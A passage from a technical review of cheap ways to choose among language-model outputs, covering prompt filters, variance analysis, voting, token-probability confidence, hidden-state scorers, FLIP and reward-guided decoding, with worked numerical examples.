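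Two further tests in the appendix vary the best-of-N setup. The first replaces Llama-3.3-70B with other language models as the prompt optimizer. The second moves samples between the response-blind and reference reward models and tracks goal completion. The second test matters most to someone with a fixed compute budget, because each sample moved to the reference model requires generating a full answer.

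As the number of prompts picked (K) grows, the advantage of filtering over random choice shrinks, and random choice does better as K approaches 16. The reversal is clearest for best-of-N, where it occurs in both domains and on all three measures.

### How much a prompt can reveal

Suppose a response-blind filter must choose between two rewrites, each with three possible answers. Answers to rewrite A score 1, 3 or 5, and answers to rewrite B score 2, 4 or 6. The averages are 3 and 4, so a perfect filter would choose B and gain one point on average over A. It could not select among B's answers, which range from 2 to 6, because its prediction for B is the same whichever answer comes out.

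In general, the variance of the scores splits into two parts:

total variance = variance of the prompts' average scores + average variance among answers to one prompt.

In the example, the total is 2.92, of which only 0.25 (9%) lies between prompts. A response-blind filter can use only that part, whereas a reference reward model can use both parts because it scores the actual answers.

Suppose that scores follow a normal distribution. Let b be the share of the variance that lies between prompts, and let ρ be the correlation between the filter's predictions and the prompts' true average scores. Choosing the best-looking of N rewrites and answering it once improves the expected score by

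gain = ρ × √b × E(N)

standard deviations, where E(N) is again the average maximum of N standard normal draws, about 2.59 for 128. If 30% of the variance lies between prompts and ρ is 0.4, the gain is 0.4 × 0.55 × 2.59, or 0.57. Answering two randomly chosen rewrites and keeping the better answer, as judged by the reference model, gains 0.56.

In this model, filtering 128 rewrites improves the result about as much as generating one extra answer. Compared with best-of-2, filtering requires 126 more rewrites but one fewer answer and two fewer reference scores. Ignoring scoring costs, it is cheaper only if 126 rewrites cost less than one answer. At HIA's length limits, the optimizer's price per token would have to be below 1/63 of the response model's. A smaller batch is often more cost-effective, because 16 rewrites achieve 68% of the gain from 128.

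The result depends heavily on both assumptions. The table shows the gain from filtering 128 rewrites, in standard deviations, with the approximate number of answers that best-of-N would need for the same gain:

| Variance between prompts | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 0.7 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.33 (fewer than 2) | 0.57 (2) | 0.82 (3) |
| 30% | 0.57 (2) | 0.99 (4) | 1.42 (8) |
| 80% | 0.93 (3 to 4) | 1.62 (12) | 2.32 (60) |

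At 30%, even a perfect predictor is no better than a reference model choosing among eight answers. More training can raise ρ, but b depends on the task and on how varied the rewrites are.

Measured values of b differ widely. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 language models for uses of a plastic bottle, giving each model ten versions of the prompt, 100 times each. For the originality of the ideas, the prompts accounted for 36.4% of the variance, the choice of model for 40.9%, combinations of prompt and model for 12.1%, and repeated sampling for 10.6%. Because HIA's response model is fixed, we calculate b by dropping the model's share and adding the combinations to the prompts' share. This gives a b of 82% for originality, but 31% for the number of ideas.

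The 82% is probably too high for HIA. Across the ten prompts, originality rose mainly with very different instructions, such as telling the model that it was the most creative person on the planet. Paraphrases, reordered information and spelling mistakes made little difference. Rewrites from one optimizer pursuing one goal may resemble each other more than the ten prompts did. The originality score is also an average over all the ideas in a response, often dozens, which removes much of the variation between repeated runs.

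One run per prompt isn't enough to estimate b. *Brittlebench* (2026), which tests how sensitive language models are to changes in wording, splits the variance into question difficulty, prompt wording and variation between runs. With a single run for each wording, any variation between runs is counted as an effect of wording, so the share for wording is an upper bound. To avoid this, someone considering a filter can take a sample of real queries, draw perhaps ten answers to each of ten rewrites of each query, and compare the spread between rewrites with the spread within them.

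### Why random choice might win at K = 16

The normal model does not predict the reversal that Nakamura and colleagues observed. With b at 30% and ρ at 0.4, the best of 16 answers to random rewrites is 1.77 standard deviations above average. If the filter chooses the 16 rewrites, their answers average 0.36 higher and vary slightly less, and the best is about 2.09 standard deviations above the same baseline. The filter's advantage shrinks as K grows but disappears only at K = 128, where the filter no longer excludes any rewrites.

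Nakamura and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that random choice wins because it keeps a more diverse set of prompts, while prediction errors limit the filter. In the normal model, random choice wins at K = 16 only if the filter shrinks the spread of the answers' scores to less than about 80% of its usual size. Even if all 16 chosen rewrites were near-copies with the same average score, variation among answers to a single prompt would keep the spread at 84%. Near-copies could make random choice win if ρ were below about 0.32, or if the favoured rewrites also produced unusually uniform answers.

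The filter considers only average scores, so the prompts it keeps may produce uniform answers. With several draws, a prompt with a lower average but more varied scores can produce a better top answer, as in the earlier forecasting example. Mahmud and colleagues show that ranking prompts by average score is safe when the final reward is an increasing linear function of that average, which is generally not the case for best-of-N or majority voting. A predictor of average scores may therefore discard variable prompts worth keeping when K is large.

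Another possible explanation is that the goal in HIA is to hit a given level, not to score as high as possible. If a predictor overestimates verbosity by one level for every rewrite of a query, it still ranks the rewrites correctly from least to most verbose. But when the goal is level 2, it will favour rewrites that actually produce level 1, and all 16 answers may miss in the same direction. Random rewrites cover more levels, and the reference model needs only one match.

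Suppose, using invented numbers, that each answer to a random rewrite has a 20% chance of matching the goal. For half of all queries the filter is well calibrated and raises that chance to 50%, but for the other half it is off by a level and lowers the chance to 2%. With one answer, the filter completes 26% of goals and random choice completes 20%. With 16 answers, random choice completes 97%, while the filter completes nearly all of the goals in the first half but only 28% in the second, or 64% overall. So the same filter, with the same accuracy, can be better than random choice at K = 1 and much worse at K = 16. Counting how many different levels the 16 answers covered for each query would show whether this happened in HIA. If it did, a simple fix would be to use the filter for only some of the K places and fill the rest at random.

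### Predicting success from logged prompts

The idea of scoring a prompt before generating an answer predates HIA. *Query-Dependent Prompt Evaluation and Optimization with Offline Inverse RL* (Sun, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2023) applied it to arithmetic problems with a method called Prompt-OIRL. Researchers who test prompts on public datasets leave behind records of which prompt was used with each question and whether the answer was right. Prompt-OIRL trains a classifier on these records to predict whether a given prompt will lead to a correct answer to a given question. For a new question, it scores a list of prompts and sends only the highest-scoring one to the response model.

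The classifier is much smaller than HIA's predictors. It uses XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, and takes as input embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The training prompts were six general instructions, such as asking the model to think step by step or to imagine a discussion among three experts. These instructions work with any question, so nobody has to write 128 new prompts for every query. With GPT-3.5 as the response model and 110 prompts to choose from, Sun and colleagues put the cost per question at $0.0006, compared with $0.10 for running all 110 and asking the model to check its own answers.

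Choosing a prompt for each question beat using the best overall prompt for every question by 8.8% when the classifier had records for several prompts. When it had records for only one prompt, the gain over always using that prompt was 24.3%. Adding new prompts to the list contributed only 1.8% in the case with several recorded prompts, so most of the benefit there came from matching questions to prompts the classifier already had records for.

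The classifier's accuracy varied widely between datasets. For GPT-3.5 with familiar prompts and new questions, it was right 96% of the time on both MAWPS and SVAMP, two sets of short word problems. On GSM8K, which has harder problems with more steps, it was right 65.6% of the time. Its predictions of success on GSM8K were right 65.7% of the time, almost the same as its overall accuracy, as one would expect if it predicted success for nearly every question. For TigerBot-13B on GSM8K, the classifier was right 64.6% of the time, compared with 63.5% when the response model checked its own answers. The classifier was much more accurate than self-checking only for LLaMA-2-7B, the weakest response model. That model got most problems wrong, so predicting failure every time would also have looked accurate.

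New wording made prediction harder too. On MAWPS, prediction accuracy for GPT-3.5 fell from 96% with familiar prompts to 80% with unfamiliar ones, even after training on five prompts. This matters for HIA because every rewrite has new wording.

### Easy questions and good prompts

A predictor can be accurate but useless for choosing a prompt. Suppose half the questions in a test are so easy that any prompt works, and the other half are so hard that none does. A predictor that only separates easy questions from hard ones will be right every time, but it will give every rewrite of a question the same score.

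In *Knowing How to Edit*, a later attempt to judge prompts without running them, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 11,530 prompts for questions on reasoning, science and law, and ran each one ten times. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter language model to predict whether a prompt would succeed in more than half of its runs. The model was right for 83.7% of the validation prompts, compared with 69% for Prompt-OIRL's type of classifier on the same data.

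Of the four signals in their evaluator, query entropy had the largest share of the learned weight, at 32.7%. It measures how much the response model's answers vary when the model gets the question without any added prompt, so it is identical for all rewrites of a question. The training and validation prompts came from the same pool, which held several prompts for each question, so the evaluator may already have learned how hard some of the validation questions were. Neither the 83.7% nor the 69% measures how often a predictor correctly identifies the better of two prompts for the same question.

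Chen and colleagues use their evaluator to decide when to edit a prompt and what to change, rather than to choose from a large batch. If it predicts failure, it also identifies the signal that contributed most, such as unstable answers, and another step revises the prompt to address it, for example by fixing the output format. With GPT-4o as the response model, accuracy rose from 83% to 90% on a legal task and from 51% to 57% on medical questions, a subject missing from the training data. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, it rose from 22% to 24%. Each test had at most 100 questions, so a two-point gain is at most two questions. The evaluator is also about twenty times the size of HIA's predictors, so screening 128 rewrites with it would take much more compute.

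### A linear model and the missing zero point

Much simpler predictors can forecast average scores across different prompts. In *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) drew 32 answers to each of 4,000 prompts from five response models and averaged their reward-model scores. For each response model, they used half the prompts to fit a linear function that predicts the average score from the prompt's embedding, then tested it on the other half.

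R² is the share of the variation in average scores that the predictions explain. With one reward model, R² was between 0.46 and 0.59, depending on the response model. Part of this predictive power comes from telling kinds of prompt apart, such as code from conversation. Within mathematics alone, R² was between 0.19 and 0.34. With another reward model, InternLM, R² within instruction-following was between −0.14 and 0.06. A negative value means that guessing the overall average would have been more accurate.

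An R² of 0.16 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.4, the value assumed for ρ in the normal model. Several within-category results are above this level and several are below it. But rewrites of a single request are more alike than unrelated prompts from one category, so the predictor has less variation to use. A ρ of 0.4 may therefore be optimistic for a linear predictor, and reaching it would depend on HIA's larger models.

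Hasanaliyev and colleagues were surprised that such predictions work. Training a reward model on comparisons leaves the zero point of its scores arbitrary for each prompt, and the average score that the predictor has to learn depends on that zero point. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that reward models develop a roughly common scale across prompts because they are trained on many prompts with few answers each, or because answers such as refusals get low scores on every prompt.

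This could be one reason for HIA's weaker results on political goals, since the reference models for those goals were trained on comparisons, while the style models were trained on ratings on a fixed scale. How much it matters depends on which prompt the reference model receives with the answer. If it always receives the user's original prompt, all the candidates for a query share one zero point, and an error in it affects only whether an answer hits the target level. If it receives the rewritten prompt, the zero point can differ between candidates, which would also distort their ranking. HIA's published pseudo-code is ambiguous because a comment mentions the modified prompt but the code passes the original.

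The same predictions can also be used to choose which model responds. Hasanaliyev and colleagues sent each prompt to whichever of the five models had the highest predicted score after a penalty for size. For two of the three reward models, this gave a better trade-off between score and cost than a rule that was given each prompt's category and used the best model for that category. HIA's predictors take the response model's name as an input, so with suitable training data they could be used to choose both the model and the rewrite. When models differ greatly in price, sending easy requests to a small one may save more than finding a slightly better wording for a large one.

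## Scoring finished answers cheaply

A score for finished answers uses their text or the numbers that the response model computed while generating them, so it can compare two answers to the same prompt, which a response-blind filter cannot do. It saves no compute on generating the answers, but it can replace a reference reward model or be used where no suitable one exists.

| Score | Access it needs | Extra cost per answer |
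|---|---|---|
| Rules on format, length or content | The answer's text | Almost nothing |
| Example test cases | The text, some tests and a safe place to run code | Milliseconds for short programs |
| Agreement | Several answers to the same prompt | Almost nothing for a vote, much more if a model has to write tests |
| Token-probability confidence | Token probabilities, in some versions for the whole vocabulary | Almost nothing |
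| Hidden-state scorers | The response model's weights and some labelled answers | A fraction of a millisecond |
| A small general model as judge | The text and a small language model | One short piece of writing |

### Rules and tests

A rule checks a property that a simple program can detect, such as whether the answer is valid JSON, stays under 100 words or mentions the refund deadline. Most rules can reject answers but can't rank the ones that pass. For example, an answer can be valid JSON and still contain the wrong values. Length gives every answer a score, but it is often a misleading measure of quality.

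A rule only helps if many bad answers break it. *Pareto Optimal Code Generation* (Orlanski, Roberts and colleagues, 2025) measured this for Python programs. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote 128 programs for each problem, and the researchers estimated how often the top-ranked of 64 programs would be correct. The problems included competition problems from CodeContests and short functions from HumanEval and MBPP.

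| Check on each program | CodeContests | HumanEval | MBPP | Programs per second (CodeContests) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6% | 84.2% | 66.4% | 64,778 |
| Syntax | 2.6% | 84.2% | 66.6% | 6,122 |
| Automatic code checker (lint) | 2.7% | 84.2% | 67.4% | 302 |
| First test case | 15.7% | 87.6% | 76.1% | 132 |
| First ten test cases | 17.1% | 92.5% | 86.1% | 121 |
| Trained scorer, 1.5 billion parameters | 6.3% | 81.4% | 69.7% | 23 |
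| Full test suite | 20.7% | 96.0% | 90.0% | 3 |

In the first five rows, the most common program wins any tie. The syntax check barely changes the result. It removes only 1.3% of programs because modern models rarely write code that doesn't parse. On CodeContests, the first ten tests remove 90% to 97% of the programs. Most of the gain there comes from the first test, and the other nine add little time because the run stops at the first failure.

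The trained scorer takes about five times as long per program as running ten tests, and it is much worse at selecting programs on all three benchmarks. Orlanski and colleagues ran the scorer on one graphics processor and the CodeContests tests on a 64-core machine; the two cost roughly the same to rent. The comparison would be more favorable to the scorer for software whose tests take a long time to set up.

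These example tests came from the same suite that defined a correct program, so every program they rejected was wrong. If a user's own examples contain mistakes, they can reject a correct program. Even when the examples are accurate, a program can pass all of them and fail on an input they don't cover, which is why ten tests still fall short of the full suite.

### Agreement among answers

Majority voting scores an answer by how often it appears among the samples, and needs no tests or labels. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025) tested it on the MATH problems with Llama-3.1-8B in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*. Accuracy was 49.1% for a single answer, 58.6% for a vote among eight and 63.4% for a vote among 64.

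Voting amplifies common mistakes, and it can't rank answers when no two match. Long programs almost never match character for character, so the unfiltered vote on CodeContests in the table is close to a random pick.

Programs can instead be compared by what they do. In a method called CodeT, the language model writes test cases as well as programs. The method runs every program on every test and puts programs that pass exactly the same tests into one group. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) uses this idea with the score

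score = (number of tests passed) × √(number of programs in the group).

For example, suppose the task is to return the median of a list, and the model has written ten tests, six with odd-length lists and four with even-length ones. Program A correctly averages the two middle values of an even-length list, but it fails two tests because the model got the expected average wrong. Programs B, C and D return the higher of the two middle values, so they fail all four even-length tests.

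| Program | Tests passed | Programs in group | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 1 | 8.0 |
| B, C and D | 6 | 3 | 10.4 |

Counting passed tests selects A, the correct program. Counting agreeing programs selects one of the other three, and so does the combined score. *Consistency Meets Verification* then treats the selected program as a reference and labels every test that program fails as invalid. Here that would discard the two tests that expose the program's mistake.

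If the task had instead asked for the higher of the two middle values, B, C and D would be right and all four even-length tests would be wrong, but the numbers in the table would be the same. No rule that uses only these numbers can distinguish the two cases, but one even-length example from the user would be enough to do so.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (2026) shows that counting passed tests and counting agreement among programs both estimate the probability that a program is correct, but from different evidence. The first relies on the tests being right, and the second on the programs not sharing an error. When one model writes the tests and the programs, a misreading of the task can affect both.

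Writing tests also makes scoring by agreement take much more compute. For its CodeT baseline, *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026) drew 100 samples per problem to generate up to 500 tests on HumanEval+, an extended version of HumanEval. On LiveCodeBench, where problems are longer, it drew 20. Writing the tests was CodeT's largest overhead. With either budget, someone choosing among 16 programs would draw more samples for tests than for programs, although each set of tests may be short.

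### Confidence from token probabilities

The response model computes token probabilities anyway while it writes, so a score based on them costs almost nothing extra. The self-certainty score of Kang and colleagues is

self-certainty = −(1/(nV)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ log(V × pᵢ(j)),

where n is the number of tokens in the answer, V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and pᵢ(j) is the probability of vocabulary token j at position i. At each position the formula measures how far the model's prediction is from a uniform distribution, in which every token is equally likely. It then averages over the positions. A uniform prediction scores zero, and the user keeps the answer with the highest score.

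The formula gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight, including those to which the model assigns almost no probability. This matters a great deal, as an example with a four-token vocabulary shows. The last column gives a shortened version, the average of −log p over the two most likely tokens.

| Probabilities of the four tokens | Self-certainty | Top two tokens only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.43 | 1.33 |
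| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 2.08 | 2.32 |
| 0.70, 0.298, 0.001, 0.001 | 2.46 | 0.78 |

In the third row, the model favors two tokens about equally, yet self-certainty is highest there because the other two tokens are so improbable. The shortened version gives that row the lowest score of the three. Self-certainty therefore depends heavily on how low the probabilities are for the rest of the vocabulary, which in a real model contains tens of thousands of tokens or more. Computing it requires all of those probabilities, so in practice the user has to run the model.

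On MATH, choosing answers by self-certainty raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 49.1% to 54.6% with eight answers and 56.7% with 64. On CRUXEval, where the model predicts the output of a short program, accuracy rose from 42.9% to 45.8% with 64 answers. Majority voting over 64 answers did better on both, reaching 63.4% on MATH and 50.4% on CRUXEval.

Other confidence measures did worse in the same study. On a set of recent maths problems, self-certainty was the only measure whose results kept improving as the number of answers rose to 64. Entropy and perplexity, two standard measures of a model's uncertainty, tended to favour longer answers. Perplexity also favoured responses that never reached a final answer, for instance because the model had started repeating itself.

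Self-certainty typically fails by occasionally giving a wrong answer a very high score. Kang and colleagues averaged self-certainty over all the responses that gave the same final answer, then chose the final answer with the highest average. With 64 samples, accuracy on MATH fell to 32.9%, far below that of a single response. A common final answer has an average near the middle of the range, so a final answer that appears only once can easily beat it if that one response has an unusually high score.

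A safer combination uses confidence to weight the votes. Rank the N answers by self-certainty and give the answer at rank r

votes = (N − r + 1)^p.

With p = 0 this is ordinary majority voting, and a very large p selects the answer with the highest confidence. If p = 1 and the four ranked answers are 12, 15, 15 and 9, then 12 gets four votes, 15 gets 3 + 2 = 5, and 9 gets one, so 15 wins. On MATH with 64 answers, the best setting of p reached 64.1%, against 63.4% for the plain vote. To get this gain of less than a point, a user would need labelled problems to tune p, because the best value changed with N.

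A confidence score would be most valuable for open-ended tasks, where voting doesn't work. On LiveCodeBench, self-certainty beat greedy decoding (a single answer at temperature zero) with both models tested, and its results improved with more samples.

### Why a later test found almost no benefit

Shyamal, Ekbote and colleagues (2026) got much less favourable results in *SCATR*. They tested several measures based on token probabilities, including the average −log p, the median, the entropy and the gap between the two most probable tokens. They also varied which part of the answer they scored, such as the whole text, the last 2,048 tokens or the least confident passages. Most of these measures were little better than chance at selecting answers, including on code, and none was reliably better than the rest.

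The biggest difference is that Shyamal and colleagues' formula used only the ten most probable tokens at each position, whereas self-certainty uses the whole vocabulary. As the four-token example shows, leaving out the improbable tokens can reverse a ranking. Their test is therefore good evidence against scores computed from the short lists of token probabilities that some interfaces return, but it doesn't directly test self-certainty.

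On code generation, Kang and colleagues compared self-certainty with greedy decoding, while Shyamal and colleagues compared their measures with a random choice among the same samples. A random choice is the better baseline for a selection score because it isolates the effect of selecting. Most of the favourable evidence for self-certainty comes from questions with one short final answer.

The models that generate the answers may matter too. Llama-3.1-8B gets about half of the MATH problems right, which leaves plenty of room for selection to improve accuracy. GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, solved 93.9% of HumanEval problems at least once in 16 tries, and the best confidence measure selected a correct answer for 91.7%. When nearly all the candidates are correct, even a good score can look no better than picking at random. This can't be the whole explanation, because OLMo-2-7B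 produced at least one correct program for 66.7% of the problems in KodCode, another programming set, and the best confidence measure selected a correct one for only 27.0%.

Kang and colleagues tested one reasoning model, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, on mid-level MATH problems. With 64 answers, self-certainty raised accuracy from 81.4% to 84.1% in a single trial, but majority voting again did better, reaching 87.6%. For code, the evidence is too mixed to rely on any of these scores without first checking that score on labelled examples from the same model and task.

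### A linear reward from hidden states

Token probabilities are the last thing a model computes before choosing a token. Before that, each layer produces a hidden state for the token, a list of a few thousand numbers that encodes the results of the model's computation so far. A scorer can learn from labelled answers which patterns in these numbers go with correct answers. Reading hidden states requires the model's weights or its provider's cooperation.

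Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, first checked whether such patterns exist. They used only linear methods to predict from Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states whether its answers to MATH problems were correct. The predictions were about 80% accurate at every layer. As with the prompt predictors, some of that accuracy could come from recognising hard questions, so a best-of-N test is more informative.

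Their scorer, SWIFT, works as follows:

1. For each token t, join the hidden states from all the layers into one long list, hₜ.
2. Apply one linear function to hₜ to get a token reward, rₜ.
3. Apply a second linear function and squash the result to between 0 and 1, which gives a weight, gₜ.
4. Score the answer with the weighted average R = Σ gₜrₜ / Σ gₜ.

If three tokens have rewards of 2, −1 and 0.5 and weights of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5, the score is 1.95 / 1.5 = 1.3, compared with a plain average of 0.5. The weights let training emphasise informative tokens. Numbers, mathematical symbols and words such as "answer" often had the largest effect.

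For Llama-3.1-8B, the two functions together have about 270,000 parameters, while the reward models in the comparison have 7 to 13 billion. Training used eight answers to each of 6,000 questions per dataset, all labelled right or wrong. With 16 answers to choose from, SWIFT selected a correct answer to 59.4% of 500 MATH problems. The best of six existing reward models did so for 52.4%, and a single answer was correct for 47.2%.

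SWIFT had an advantage over those six models because it was trained on answers from the same response model to the same kind of question. A fairer comparison is with a 7-billion-parameter reward model that Guo and colleagues fine-tuned on the same labelled answers, although they updated only a small set of added weights. Averaged over three response models and three values of N, SWIFT scored 57.5% on MATH and the fine-tuned model scored 51.1%. On the easier GSM8K problems, the scores were close, at 89.0% and 88.4%.

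This comparison leaves out majority voting. With 64 answers from Llama-3.1-8B, SWIFT reached 62.6% on MATH, and voting reached 63.4% in the test by Kang and colleagues. The sampling settings and the problems selected differed, so the numbers aren't exactly comparable. Still, SWIFT with its 48,000 labelled answers seems about as accurate as voting, which needs no labels. A hidden-state scorer is more promising where voting is impossible.

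The scorer can work with less information. With states from four layers of Llama-3.1-8B, its accuracy averaged 74.5% across three datasets, compared with 74.6% when it used all 33 sets of states. A version trained on the model's raw output scores, which the model converts into token probabilities, averaged 52.8% on MATH, well below the full version but about level with the best existing reward model. That version could in principle work with a closed model whose provider shares these scores. Either way, each new response model needs its own scorer.

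### SCATR and the size of the calibration set

SCATR uses even less of the hidden state. It takes the state of the answer's last token at the next-to-last layer and feeds it to a small neural network with two or three hidden layers. The network estimates the probability that the answer is correct. Training requires a calibration set, a small set of answers with trusted labels. Shyamal and colleagues labelled programs by running tests on them, and labelled maths answers by comparing them with the solution.

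Each scorer was trained on one dataset and tested on another. The scorer tested on KodCode, for example, was trained on 16 answers to each of the 164 problems in HumanEval. This test is harder than the one used for SWIFT, and more realistic, since users rarely have labels for the exact questions they will ask next. The scorers were compared with ReasonFlux-PRM-1.5B, a process reward model with 1.5 billion parameters. All the results below are for 16 candidate answers per problem.

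| Response model and test set | Best confidence measure | Process reward model | SCATR | At least one of 16 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, HumanEval | 91.7% | 89.8% | 93.2% | 93.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, KodCode | 83.8% | 82.5% | 86.8% | 94.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, HumanEval | 90.0% | 87.6% | 90.4% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, KodCode | 87.0% | 84.6% | 88.2% | 93.7% |
| OLMo-2-7B, HumanEval | 31.7% | 32.9% | 35.0% | 73.4% |
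| OLMo-2-7B, KodCode | 27.0% | 29.3% | 33.1% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, HumanEval | 56.1% | 60.4% | 59.3% | 87.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, KodCode | 61.3% | 64.5% | 67.1% | 90.8% |

With GPT-OSS-20B on HumanEval, SCATR was 3.4 points more accurate than the process reward model and took 0.18 milliseconds to score an answer, compared with 132 milliseconds for the reward model. Scoring was therefore about 700 times faster, but the total time for a query would fall much less, because generating a long reasoned answer takes far longer than 132 milliseconds.

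SCATR lost one of the eight comparisons, with Qwen3-1.7B on HumanEval, by 1.1 points, or about two of the 164 problems. Its accuracy there had a standard deviation of 8.1 points across repeated runs, so the loss is effectively a tie. Its 2.6-point win with the same model on KodCode is just as uncertain, with a standard deviation of 12.2 points.

The process reward model was weak on code. For the two largest response models, it was worse at selecting answers than the best confidence measure in every case, even though confidence measures did little better than chance. Shyamal and colleagues picked the best measure after seeing the results, which makes confidence look somewhat better than it is. Still, much of SCATR's lead in those four rows comes from the weakness of the larger scorer.

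Selection also often fails when the response model is weak. OLMo-2-7B wrote at least one correct program for 73.4% of HumanEval problems, but SCATR selected a correct one for only 35.0%. It therefore picked a wrong program for more than half of the problems where a correct one was available.

On maths, SCATR was less consistent. On AIME, a difficult school competition, it selected a correct answer from GPT-OSS-20B 89.8% of the time, behind both the process reward model (92.2%) and the best confidence measure (93.3%). Each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so these gaps amount to one or two problems. Weighting a vote by SCATR's scores raised the result to 94.0%, and raised the result for Qwen3-1.7B from 48.9% to 55.2%. A larger, 7-billion-parameter process reward model beat SCATR by 5.3 points on 500 MATH problems answered by Qwen2.5-14B.

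A few dozen labelled problems may be enough for a calibrated scorer to match a confidence measure, and each problem beyond the first hundred or so adds little. With GPT-OSS-20B, a scorer calibrated on about 16 HumanEval problems, a tenth of the set, selected correct KodCode programs 78.8% of the time. This was worse than the best confidence measure, which uses no labels. The rate rose to 84.7% with 41 problems and 86.8% with all 164. A scorer calibrated on 100 KodCode problems selected correct HumanEval programs 92.4% of the time, compared with 93.2% when calibrated on the full 1,000.

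Shyamal and colleagues found that more elaborate networks, such as ones that combined several layers or read the last ten tokens, gave no consistent gain over the simple version either.

### FLIP: guessing the question from the answer

Hidden-state scorers are no use for a closed model, and they learn from labels of right and wrong, which many requests don't have. A common alternative is to ask another language model to judge the answers. Small models are cheap to run but poor judges. Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026), in *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, give them an easier job with a method called FLIP:

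1. Show the small model an answer, without the user's instruction.
2. Ask it to write the instruction that most likely produced the answer.
3. Compare the words of this guess with those of the real instruction, and use the overlap as the score.

The overlap measure is F1, computed after removing punctuation and articles. If the guess has *a* words, the real instruction has *b* words and they share *c*, then F1 = 2*c* / (*a* + *b*). It is 1 when the two contain the same words and 0 when they share none.

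In one example, the user asks for the root meaning of "politics" and wants an emoji at the end of every sentence. The better answer has an emoji after each of its three sentences. From this answer, the small model guesses that the instruction was to explain the meaning and development of the term over time, "including an emoji representation of politics". The guess has 14 words, the real instruction has 13, and they share five, so F1 is 10/27, or 0.37. The worse answer has a single emoji at the end, from which the model guesses "Define politics, including its origins and main topics of study." Two of the guess's ten words match, so F1 is 4/23, or 0.17.

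FLIP ranks these answers correctly, although two of the five matching words in the first guess are "of". In another example, about the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb, the on-topic answer scored 0.341 and an answer that drifted into the history of public opinion scored 0.318. When scores are this close, FLIP can easily rank the worse answer higher.

Wang and colleagues tested 13 models of 270 million to 8 billion parameters on RewardBench 2, where a scorer picks the best of four answers and guessing is right 25% of the time. They left out the safety questions and those with one-word answers. FLIP averaged 34.5%, while the best of three methods that asked the same models to judge directly averaged 21.0%.

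The direct judgements fell below chance partly because unreadable verdicts and ties counted as wrong. When only readable verdicts count, FLIP leads 40.2% to 34.3%. This advantage is smaller than the headline improvement of 79.6%, which is relative to the average score of all three judging methods. Unreadable verdicts are still a problem for anyone running such a judge automatically.

FLIP's results vary greatly by type of question:

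| Part of RewardBench 2 | Best direct judgement | FLIP | Trained reward model, 0.6 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus (staying on topic) | 27.3% | 59.6% | 79.5% |
| Factuality | 20.0% | 27.9% | 58.0% |
| Precise instruction following | 18.0% | 23.3% | 40.0% |
| Maths | 21.2% | 27.2% | 71.6% |

Nearly all of the improvement over chance comes from Focus. An off-topic answer leads the small model to guess a question whose words don't match the user's. A wrong calculation often leaves the guess unchanged, because the answer still makes it clear what the user asked. Some factual errors do change the guess. If the question is which animal symbolises the United States and the answer is the panda, the model may guess that the question was about China, but even then only one word of the guess would be wrong.

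In best-of-N, using FLIP to choose among 16 answers raised accuracy from 54.0% to 62.5% on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, and from 23.7% to 27.1% on a sample of MATH problems. Wang and colleagues also tried skipping the small model and counting the words that the instruction shares with the answer itself. On IFEval, this rule reached 58.7% with two answers but fell to 52.3% with 16, below the accuracy of a single answer. The small model's guess therefore adds useful information that the word count alone lacks.

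Restating the instruction in an answer can raise the answer's score. When Wang and colleagues added a paraphrase of the instruction to bad answers, FLIP's accuracy fell, though it remained more accurate than direct judgements under similar attacks. FLIP is also unsuitable for instructions that the model should refuse, because a harmful answer reveals the instruction better than a refusal does. Very short answers don't contain enough information to reconstruct the instruction, and if an answer is in another language, the reconstruction may share no words with the original.

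FLIP calls a small model once for each answer, and the model writes a short explanation and its guess, using up to 512 tokens in these tests. A trained reward model of the same size doesn't have to write anything, so the 0.6-billion-parameter one in the table probably uses less compute than FLIP. It is probably also more accurate, even allowing for slightly different scoring rules. However, its makers trained this series of models on 26 million preference pairs. FLIP makes sense mainly for someone whose task is unlike anything existing reward models cover and who has no preference data to train a new one.

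## Scoring an answer while it is being written

Scoring answers only after they are finished can't reduce the compute used to write them. A program that scores unfinished answers can stop weak ones early or change what the response model writes next, but the start of an answer is limited evidence about the whole.

### Adding a reward at every token

Reward-guided decoding changes the odds of each token as the response model writes. At each step, a program takes the k likeliest next tokens, adds each one to the text so far, and asks a reward model to score the k extended texts. It then computes

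score of a token = log(its probability) + β × (reward of the text with that token added)

and draws the next token with a probability proportional to e^score, which equals the original probability times e^(β × reward). The weight β sets how strongly the reward counts.

Suppose a user asks about combining two medicines, and the answer so far is "You can take them". The table shows three possible next tokens, their invented rewards, and their new probabilities for two values of β.

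| Next token | Original probability | Reward | With β = 1 | With β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| together | 60% | 0 | 28% | 1% |
| if | 30% | 1 | 38% | 13% |
| only | 10% | 2 | 34% | 86% |

For β = 1, the products are 0.6, 0.3 × e = 0.82 and 0.1 × e² = 0.74, and dividing each by their sum gives the new probabilities. With β = 3, the token that was least likely under the response model is chosen most of the time, so an error in the rewards would largely override the response model. Adding the same constant to all three rewards leaves the new probabilities unchanged, so it doesn't matter here that the reward model has no fixed zero point. The reward can also include a penalty for unsafe text, as in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026).

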